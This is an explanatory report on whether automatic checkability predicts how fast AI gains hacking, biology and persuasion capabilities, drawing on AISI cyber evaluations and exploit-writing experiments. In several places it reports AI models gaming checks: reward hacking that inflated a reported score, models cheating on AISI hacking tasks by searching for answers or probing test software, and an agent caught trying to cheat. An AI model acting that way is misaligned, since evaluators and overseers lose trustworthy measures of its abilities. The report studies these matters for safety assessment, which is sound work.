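# Does ease of checking predict how fast AI gains dangerous capabilities? Hacking, biology and persuasion compared

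## The claim that automatically checked skills grow fastest, applied to misuse

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have improved quickly at mathematics and programming, while their progress in many other kinds of work has been slower or harder to see. One influential explanation is that a model improves fastest at tasks where a computer program can decide, with no person involved, whether an attempt succeeded. A checker is such a program, or any other procedure that does the same job.

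Three dangerous skills recur in discussions of AI misuse: breaking into computer systems, making biological weapons, and persuading people on a large scale, whether to shift their politics or to take their money. A program can often confirm that a break-in worked. An experiment in a wet lab, where people physically handle biological or chemical materials, may take days or weeks to give a result, and a change of mind is hard to measure. If AI learns easily checked skills fastest, hacking should become dangerous first, and governments and AI companies could put safeguards against it in place first.

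### How training with an automatic checker works

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and picks up general knowledge and a rough ability at many tasks. Everything after that is post-training. In one common form, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for an automatic check, because no program can determine whether a piece of advice is good.

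*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models, kept this scheme but put a checker in place of the reward model. It introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and applied the method to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can test, such as a limit on the length of an answer. Training of this kind runs as a loop:

1. The developer collects many problems and a checker for each, for instance the known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests that a piece of code must pass.
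2. The model attempts one problem several times. Its output has some randomness, so the attempts differ.
3. The checker gives each attempt a mark, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The training algorithm compares each mark with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

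Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and two pass. The average mark is 0.125, so each success is 0.875 above average and each failure is 0.125 below. The adjustment strongly reinforces each of the two successes and slightly discourages each of the 14 failures. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, and the method can strengthen approaches that no person has written down.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way. According to *CAPE* (2025), a paper on a rival training method, DeepSeek used simple rules to reward the model, based on whether a mathematical answer was right and what a compiler (the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run) reported about the code. Those rules were enough to bring out reasoning ability without any human preferences.

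### Wei's claim and its five conditions

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this experience into a general claim. He starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. Other tasks run the opposite way: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, and finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability in his sense has five parts:

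- Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
- Fast checking: a verdict takes seconds.
- Many checks at once: a developer can test a large number of solutions in parallel.
- Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Graded quality: solutions can rank from better to worse, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Wei concedes that most AI benchmarks (standard test sets) mark each answer as simply right or wrong, with no degrees of quality. Averaging over many questions still gives a graded score. He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. So how easily a field can be checked depends partly on developers' work, and a field that is hard to check one year may become easier to check later.

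Low noise is easy to get wrong. If a model can satisfy the checker without doing the task, training may teach it to do so, which is called reward hacking. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes a task where the reward depended on reports about a repair job. Training drove the reported score close to its maximum while actual progress on the repairs fell.

Checkers for hacking also have problems. In the talk *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026), a Carnegie Mellon professor and chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, notes that real programs often contain flaws unknown to the person who set the exercise. A checker that expects one particular flaw may therefore reject a correct answer, while one that accepts any flaw lets the model earn its reward repeatedly from the same easy flaw. He says half of the hand-built programs in one expensive US government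 contest had flaws that the designers had missed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's report on a model trained partly on hacking tasks, calls for a check that is "accurate, deterministic, and cheap". It rejects language models as judges because their verdicts on the same submission changed from run to run.

Wei states his law more strongly than his evidence supports. He observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore includes few hard-to-check tasks, so it cannot show that AI would have progressed more slowly on them. Wei also uses the word "proportional" without giving a unit of measurement.

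Read strictly, the claim is about how easy it is to train AI to do a task, not how fast its skill will grow. Wei's essay reappears under the name "verifier's rule" in a longer collection, *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, where he compares the rule with a problem in the theory of computation and says it makes no claim about how long AI would take to solve anything. He also extends it to physical work, such as the search for a better catalyst, provided people find ways to measure the results quickly and at scale. The step from "easier to train" to "grows faster" depends on another of his remarks, that he thinks digital progress has been faster than physical progress because iteration is faster. Marc Brooker (2026) reaches a similar view from software engineering. He argues that building websites will prove harder for AI in the long run than it first appears, because the final judges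 are people, who give feedback slowly and inconsistently.

### Why a checker alone is not enough

A checker teaches nothing when every attempt gets the same mark. If all 16 attempts fail, each one equals the group's average and the algorithm has no difference to work with; the same is true if all 16 pass. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a mathematical comparison of training algorithms, calls this a "silent group". Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent. All 16 pass with probability p^16 and all 16 fail with probability (1 − p)^16. The group has mixed results, and so teaches something, with probability

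1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16.

*DAPO* (2025) describes an openly published training system that handles silent groups by sampling extra problems and discarding those on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. The extra sampling takes more computation. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a model needs on average 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to get at least one pass and one fail on the same problem, where p is its chance of passing on each attempt.

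| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed | Average attempts until results are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,000 |

Even a lucky success may teach the model less than it should. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that on very hard problems this kind of resampling magnifies the penalty on wrong attempts far more than the reward for the rare right one, so the model learns mostly to avoid the specific mistakes it has already made.

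Developers can supply the necessary prior skill in several ways. Wei mentions imitation, in which the model copies successful solutions until its pass rate rises above zero and only then learns from its own attempts. Skill can also transfer from training on other tasks. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, thinks that ordinary programming skill carried models over the starting barrier in hacking. He is discussing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and he labels his account of its training as speculation. Developers can also give partial credit. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon test described by the research institute Epoch AI, scores an attack by how many stages it gets through. A training checker that worked the same way could score one failed attack higher than another, which would give the algorithm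 something to learn from.

This makes timing harder to forecast. When p rises from 0.001 to 0.01, mixed groups become about nine times as common, but an observer sees only that the model's failures have dropped from 999 to 990 in 1,000 attempts. Progress may therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then seem sudden. When models are weak, a checkable task can even look uncheckable. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, the earliest models got so little right that a checker would have found nothing worth marking, and an observer could have concluded that the task was impossible to verify.

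### Four uses of a checker

Training is only one use of a checker. Training changes the model itself, so every later user gets the skill unless the developer blocks it. It also requires access to the model's parameters, and outsiders have that only for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

A checker also lets a user run the same model on a task repeatedly until an attempt passes. With a 1% chance per independent attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 300 give 95%. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), had this in mind when he called exploit outcomes "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials" and added that an AI agent never gets bored. (An exploit is an input or program that turns a software flaw into something the attacker wants.) More computation does increase success in hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive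 cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers allowed it ten million tokens (short chunks of text) instead of two million. The time horizon is the length of hacking task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a set success rate. Some of that gain may come from longer work on one attempt rather than from fresh tries. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a related pattern on simulated networks. Each time the computation used to run the model was multiplied by a given factor, progress increased by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of a plateau.

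Researchers also use checkers to measure progress, so a skill that nobody can score will seem not to grow, which can make comparisons between fields misleading. Even in hacking, scores reflect only what the checker covers. AISI says its test networks have no active defenders and don't penalize actions that would set off alerts, so a high score doesn't show how a model would do against a well-defended system.

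Last, attackers can use a checker to confirm that an attack worked. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, point out that AI agents can go after thousands of targets and stay profitable at small success rates. The attacker sees which few attempts succeeded and ignores the rest. A fraudster gets the same kind of confirmation when money arrives, whether or not any developer trained a model on that signal. Biology offers no comparably quick confirmation.

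### The forecast for misuse

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, comes closest to making this forecast in advance. Withers writes that hacking offers "clear and immediate metrics", unlike "domains that rely on subjective assessment or extended monitoring". He expects finding and exploiting flaws to yield strong training signals because a program can often grade those tasks automatically and in bulk. Scores he had already seen were rising. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Anthropic's models had gone from 20% in February 2025 to about 55% in May. He also reports, awkwardly for the forecast, that experts at the time generally agreed AI had so far helped attackers most with social engineering, the manipulation of people.

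Several other statements date from April 2026 or later, after the news of Mythos Preview, so they are as much explanations as predictions. Beren calls hacking "almost the perfect RLVR task" (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) calls finding exploits "a clearly defined, verifiable search problem". Brumley says hacking suits reinforcement learning because many of its stages have an observable success condition. He also reports supplying some partner companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month, so he has both first-hand knowledge and a commercial interest.

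The forecast for persuasion is mostly informal. A reader commenting on *Slightly super persuasion will do* guesses that superhuman mathematics and programming will arrive long before superhuman persuasion, whose feedback loop is "pretty long". But the reader also notes that models are already somewhat persuasive, and suspects that the guess is wrong. For biology, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio explains in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* that hacking came first because a model can act directly within digital systems, while biological harm requires someone to obtain materials and carry out physical work. SecureBio's index of biological test scores is rising across model generations, and the organisation still expects biology to follow the same path as hacking.

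Set against Wei's five conditions, the three fields compare roughly as follows.

| Condition | Hacking | Wet-lab biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Strong for exploits, weaker for stealth or choice of target | Fairly strong: an experiment works or fails, though the cause of a failure is often unclear | Weak: a stated opinion may differ from a lasting belief or an action |
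| Fast checking | Strong: often seconds or minutes | Weak: often days or weeks | Mixed: minutes for a survey answer, months for a lasting change |
| Many checks at once | Strong: copies of a program are cheap | Weak: benches, materials and trained hands are scarce | Mixed: each attempt needs a person, but online studies can recruit thousands |
| Low noise | Strong with a careful checker | Mixed: technique and materials vary | Weak for one conversation, better for averages |
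| Graded quality | Mixed: needs a ladder of stages | Mixed: some steps have measurable yields | Strong in form: opinion scales have many points |

The conditions put hacking first but do not settle the order of biology and persuasion. Biological tests give clearer answers but take longer, whereas people respond to a persuasive message quickly but each response is weak evidence of whether it works. If a message moves opinion by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 30, a study would need roughly 560 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of significance. That is slow feedback for a single adjustment to a model, though a large company could easily run such a study. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than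 tasks that are hard to check for other reasons. On that view, dangerous capabilities should develop sooner in biology, where the main obstacle to checking is cost, than in persuasion.

A lead in hacking might owe as much to AI companies' money and attention as to automatic checking. Beren says that performance jumps when a task suits automatic checking and AI companies also choose to work on it. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve programming, and much of that skill carries over to hacking.

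### Four predictions and what would count against them

1. Hacking ability grows faster than ability in wet-lab biology or persuasion. The three have no common unit, since researchers measure hacking in hours of skilled work, laboratory help by how much better people do with AI than without it, and persuasion in percentage points of opinion. Human performance offers a rough common yardstick: how soon AI, or a novice with AI help, reached the level of an expert. The prediction fails if that happened in persuasion or at the laboratory bench as early as in hacking. If hacking merely kept pace with general ability, the checker would have added little.

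2. Within hacking, the checkable parts grow fastest. This is a better test of the mechanism, because commercial interest and background knowledge differ less inside one field than between fields. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it, and judges that Mythos Preview was a major advance in the latter. Staying unnoticed in a defended network or deciding which stolen files matter is harder to score. Equal growth in those skills, on tests with active defenders, would count against the prediction. An absence of such tests would not count in its favour.

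3. In biology, models master written problems with answer keys before AI helps people much at the bench. An answer key meets most of Wei's conditions at once, and expert reference answers help even where wording varies: Su and colleagues, whose work *CAPE* summarises, found that different models largely agreed when they marked answers in medicine and chemistry against such references. Bench work also draws on tacit knowledge, which Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* describes as the gap between written protocols and real laboratory practice. The order alone proves little, since students too pass written examinations before they become skilled with their hands. A wide and lasting gap would be more telling. If novices' laboratory results improved in step with models' written scores, the prediction would be wrong.

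4. Persuasion improves slowly unless someone builds a usable measure of it. That could be a reward model trained on people's responses, or something like the training environments that *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) made from existing records of people persuading one another. The word "unless" makes this prediction slippery, because a defender could credit any fast gain to some measure after the fact. It needs evidence about how the gain came about. Large improvements in models that nobody had trained on a measure of persuasion would count against it, and so would a good measure that brought little improvement when developers trained on it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports a set of experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans. That is a high level of skill for a field with poor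 feedback, and whether it refutes the prediction depends on what kind of training produced it.

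## The UK AI Security Institute's measurements of AI hacking, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has used two kinds of test to track how fast AI's hacking ability grows. The first is a suite of short, self-contained tasks that each require a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. The second is the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model attempts a long attack and AISI scores how far it gets.

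Both kinds of test have automatic checkers. In a short task, the model usually has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, and a program checks whether the model submitted the right string. On a range, a program records which stages of the attack the model has completed.

### How AISI estimates a time horizon

AISI explained its method in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It has four steps:

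1. AISI gives each short task a length, which is the time a human security expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
2. A model attempts each task several times, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.
3. AISI fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to 80%.
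4. AISI takes the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve through those models' horizons, which gives a doubling time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI would expect the model to succeed in four out of five attempts at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the token cap is the same.

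A common form for the curve in step 3 is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of only one hour. The stricter bar gives much lower numbers, but as long as b is similar from model to model, the two horizons double at the same rate. AISI's estimate of November 2025 was indeed eight months under both bars.

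The token cap makes results comparable over time. It also lets AISI calculate a horizon for recent models, which succeed too often without a cap. But 2.5 million tokens is a small budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that a run of 100 million tokens with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost roughly $2.

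### From beginner tasks to a doubling every 4.7 months

In early 2023 the best models could complete only hacking tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. By mid-2025 the best models could complete tasks that take an expert more than an hour. Both figures are based on a 50% success rate and experts' estimates of how long the tasks take.

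AISI also sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need. Apprentice tasks call for roughly one to three years in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks for three to ten, and expert tasks for more than ten. Models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

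In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the second about 5.9 times. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster rate.

The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, independently tested models on 291 hacking tasks and had ten security professionals take part for a human comparison. Lyptus found that the models' horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, when it was 30 seconds, and every 5.7 months since 2024.

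| Estimate | Success bar | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, from late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, from 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, from 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Part of the difference between AISI's two estimates may come from the choice of starting date. The February estimate starts in late 2024, while the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the eight-month figure for a record going back to early 2023, and called that figure an upper bound. The revision therefore does not mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. The rate in the Lyptus figures also looks slower when the series includes the early years.

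Both series suggest that growth sped up around 2024. AISI dates its faster trend from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, was trained on mathematics and code that a program could mark. The timing fits the theory that automatic checking drives progress, but it is weak evidence because developers also changed their training data, computing budgets and the tools they gave models over the same period.

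The two series still differ on the recent rate. Lyptus's doubling time is 5.7 months and AISI's is 4.7, which makes Lyptus's growth about a quarter slower per year. Different tasks and success thresholds could explain the gap. When AISI left out any single model, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus's figure lies outside that range, but the range only reflects the choice of models and doesn't account for other errors, such as mistakes in the human times.

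Those mistakes could considerably change the estimated doubling time. A doubling time of 4.7 months amounts to about 3.2 doublings over the roughly 15 months between late 2024 and February 2026. If experts had overestimated the length of the harder tasks by a factor of two and judged the easier ones correctly, one of those doublings would disappear and the doubling time would be nearly seven months.

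### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reach the end of the scale

In April 2026 two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both of AISI's trends. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill largely to general improvements in coding and reasoning. AISI expected six tasks in its suite to take an expert at least eight hours, and the longest to take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and completed the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

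A test can't determine a model's time horizon if its tasks are too easy. AISI could tell that the two models were above the trend, but only roughly how far. It said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI published no new headline doubling time between May and late November 2026.

The scale is also weakest for the longest tasks. Only six tasks are rated at eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. A larger set might have included long tasks that the models fail.

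The scores by difficulty level are another reason for caution. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average success rates on AISI's expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, OpenAI's previous model. So the two leading models failed nearly a third of their attempts at expert tasks around the time that they were almost perfect on the longest tasks. Tasks that take a person all day aren't necessarily hard for a model. AISI later found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

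Epoch AI combined about fifteen public hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, which supports AISI's finding of a jump. GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead, although the two models performed about equally well on AISI's short tasks. The evidence for a break in the trend is therefore stronger for Mythos Preview than for GPT-5.5.

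Cheating by models could inflate any of these scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, for instance by searching the internet for a solution or probing the test software for the answer. The checker tests only whether the flag is right, so it can't detect this. AISI also reviews the records of its runs by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has entered its published results.

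### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Short tasks test one skill at a time. To test whether models could carry out many steps in sequence, AISI built two simulated environments, called ranges. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and starts with the intruder already inside the network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. That attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

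AISI published two rounds of results for both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The second round used a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

| Model and date of results | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
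| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 2 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |

Progress was more gradual when measured by steps completed than by ranges finished. No model had finished either range before April, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22.

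When an attack has many steps, a small gain in reliability per step greatly increases the chance of completing it. If the steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, a model would need 96.3% reliability per step to finish all 32 steps in three runs out of ten. At 98.4%, it would finish in six out of ten. Real attacks are less regular, since a model can retry a step or get permanently stuck on one. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower while still in the ordinary office systems, so its skill with industrial equipment was not tested.

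Ten attempts is a small sample: if both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45% on The Last Ones, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The difference between two and three completions for GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

Still, the results came sooner than Anthropic's forecast implied. When the company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI published its first results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April.

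Both ranges lacked active defenders and contained weaknesses their designers had added. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

### What larger token budgets change

No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, twelve times the cap that AISI uses for its time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, examined how far the cap affects the measured trend. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the time horizon at the frontier was roughly 2 hours. With 50 million it was about 14 hours. (That is longer than the 12-hour task that was the longest in the suite in May, so it may depend on extending the fitted curve.)

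AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a person would need for the same task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task would take billions. A fixed token cap therefore limits models most on long tasks, where they may fail only because they ran out of tokens.

Newer models also make better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Applied to a doubling time of 4.7 months, that would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months, or growth of 17 times a year. AISI did not publish that figure, and the doubling time at the lower budget may not have been 4.7 months over that year. But the calculation shows how much the measured rate of progress can depend on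 the tester's token limit.

Checkers contributed directly to these large-budget results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 71 short hacking tasks and The Last Ones, AISI told each model whether it had completed the task, but not how close it was. A model that submitted a wrong flag therefore had reason to keep looking, as an attacker would after a failed exploit.

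AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work and recover from mistakes, as in code, hacking and mathematics. Results from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that a second model marks against criteria written by doctors, fit this idea, since every model stopped improving within the usual computation budget. But the models had no tools on HealthBench, while in the hacking tasks they could run commands on a computer and see what happened. The early plateau could therefore come from having nothing to experiment with, rather than from lacking a reliable way to check answers. The finding also concerns how much a finished model gains from working longer, not how fast each new generation improves.

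### A hardened network in December 2026

By the middle of 2026 AISI needed harder tests. On 1 December it reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. The network ran automated protection software and, unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted route to the goal.

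AISI gave the models an objective and no hints. To succeed, a model had to supply one correct administrator credential, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, so the final check was as simple as the one in a capture-the-flag task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

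Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The institute had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, and progress still exceeded them. It said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it describing the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools in ways that it had not observed on earlier ranges.

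A rise from 0% to 100% is the largest jump a test can show. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its tests, found a smaller gap on a broader set of problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges on real systems and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, about two and a half times as many but still fewer than half.

Several features of Zero Energy made it easier than AISI had intended or than a real target might be. An error in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first, although they still had no login details. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation. It had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results gave no evidence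 that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The result doesn't extend the series of doubling times either. In May AISI judged that its two ranges were too few to use for time horizons, and one more range doesn't change that much. AISI has therefore published no new doubling time for the period with the fastest progress on record.

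### Hacking and software engineering improve at nearly the same rate

METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software engineering. AISI used METR's results for leading models from late 2024 onwards to calculate a doubling time, with the same 80% threshold it uses for hacking. The doubling time was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview, or growth of about 7.2 times a year, and 4 months with it. AISI's pre-Mythos figure for hacking was 4.7 months, but leaving out a single model could shift that to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the two rates are too close to tell apart.

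At AISI's standard budget, the horizon for hacking did not grow faster than the horizon for programming in general. This counts against the version of the forecast in which hacking has a special advantage as a subject for training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product of general gains in programming and in the ability to work unaided.

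The comparison is consistent with the broader claim that easily checked skills grow fastest, but adds little support for it, because programs can score most of METR's software tasks too. Wei's account would predict that two checkable skills grow at the same rate, but so would any theory on which models are getting better at everything. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites METR research that found similar trends in mathematics, competitive programming and on-screen computer use. Programs can mark answers in those fields as well. A proper test would need a time horizon for work that is hard to check, such as managing a negotiation or judging which research project is worth pursuing.

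The method may also partly explain the near-match. Both series measure difficulty in human time, but an extra hour of expert hacking may add more or less difficulty than an extra hour of programming. The token cap also matters. If the hacking trend is much steeper at 50 million tokens, hacking might improve faster than software at large budgets, or software might speed up just as much. Only a comparison using the same token budgets for both fields could show which is true.

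AISI's suite is also limited for this purpose because its tasks have a flag to find. The doubling time would look the same even if models had not improved since 2023 at staying hidden or picking a valuable target.

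## Writing exploits when a program can confirm success

In most of AISI's tests, a model looks for a flag in a purpose-built environment. Attackers work on ordinary software and often have no earlier exploit to copy. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) tested whether AI agents could write exploits for a flaw that was not yet public. He did not train the models, so his results are evidence of how much a checker helps someone who only uses one.

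### Heelan's experiment

Heelan chose QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. An agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had already found a previously unknown flaw in it. He then built agents on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked them to write exploits for that flaw in six scenarios. The scenarios differed in which security protections were on, the restrictions on the exploit, and what it had to achieve.

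The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most scenarios took less than an hour. Heelan ran each agent ten times with a limit of 30 million tokens per run. A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. Only the hardest scenario needed more tokens. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens, for about $50. Heelan had four agents working on it at once, so he puts the true cost closer to $150.

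After each attempt, a program tested whether the exploit had made QuickJS do something it normally can't. In some scenarios, opening a network connection proved that the exploit worked, because QuickJS can't normally open one. Nobody had to read or understand the exploit. Heelan also examined the results, and heise online's *AI and Security* reports that he caught one of the AIs trying to cheat.

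Heelan cautions that success against QuickJS doesn't prove that the same models could break a major browser, because QuickJS has roughly a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. The agents also found no new general way to defeat any protection. They used known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do, and combined them in new ways. GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario was new to Heelan, though he suspects that some specialists already know the approach.

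The experiment also used only one flaw. Another flaw in the same program might have been much harder to exploit, and an agent that can exploit the flaw in one scenario has already done part of the work for the other five. Heelan urges AI companies and government institutes to test harder targets, using billions of tokens to attack software such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, and to publish the number of exploits even if it is zero.

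### Tasks limited by tokens instead of people

Heelan concludes that the limit on a group's ability to develop exploits and break into networks will soon be its "token throughput over time" and not the number of hackers it employs. He calls this industrialisation, and a task must meet two conditions for it to happen:

- An agent can search for a solution without human help. It needs a place to work, suitable tools, and enough skill that extra tokens lead it to new possibilities.
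- The agent can check its solution quickly and accurately, again without a person.

Heelan's second condition closely matches Wei's requirements of fast, low-noise checking. But Heelan applies it to a model that has already been trained, so this checking can't be the source of the skill in his first condition.

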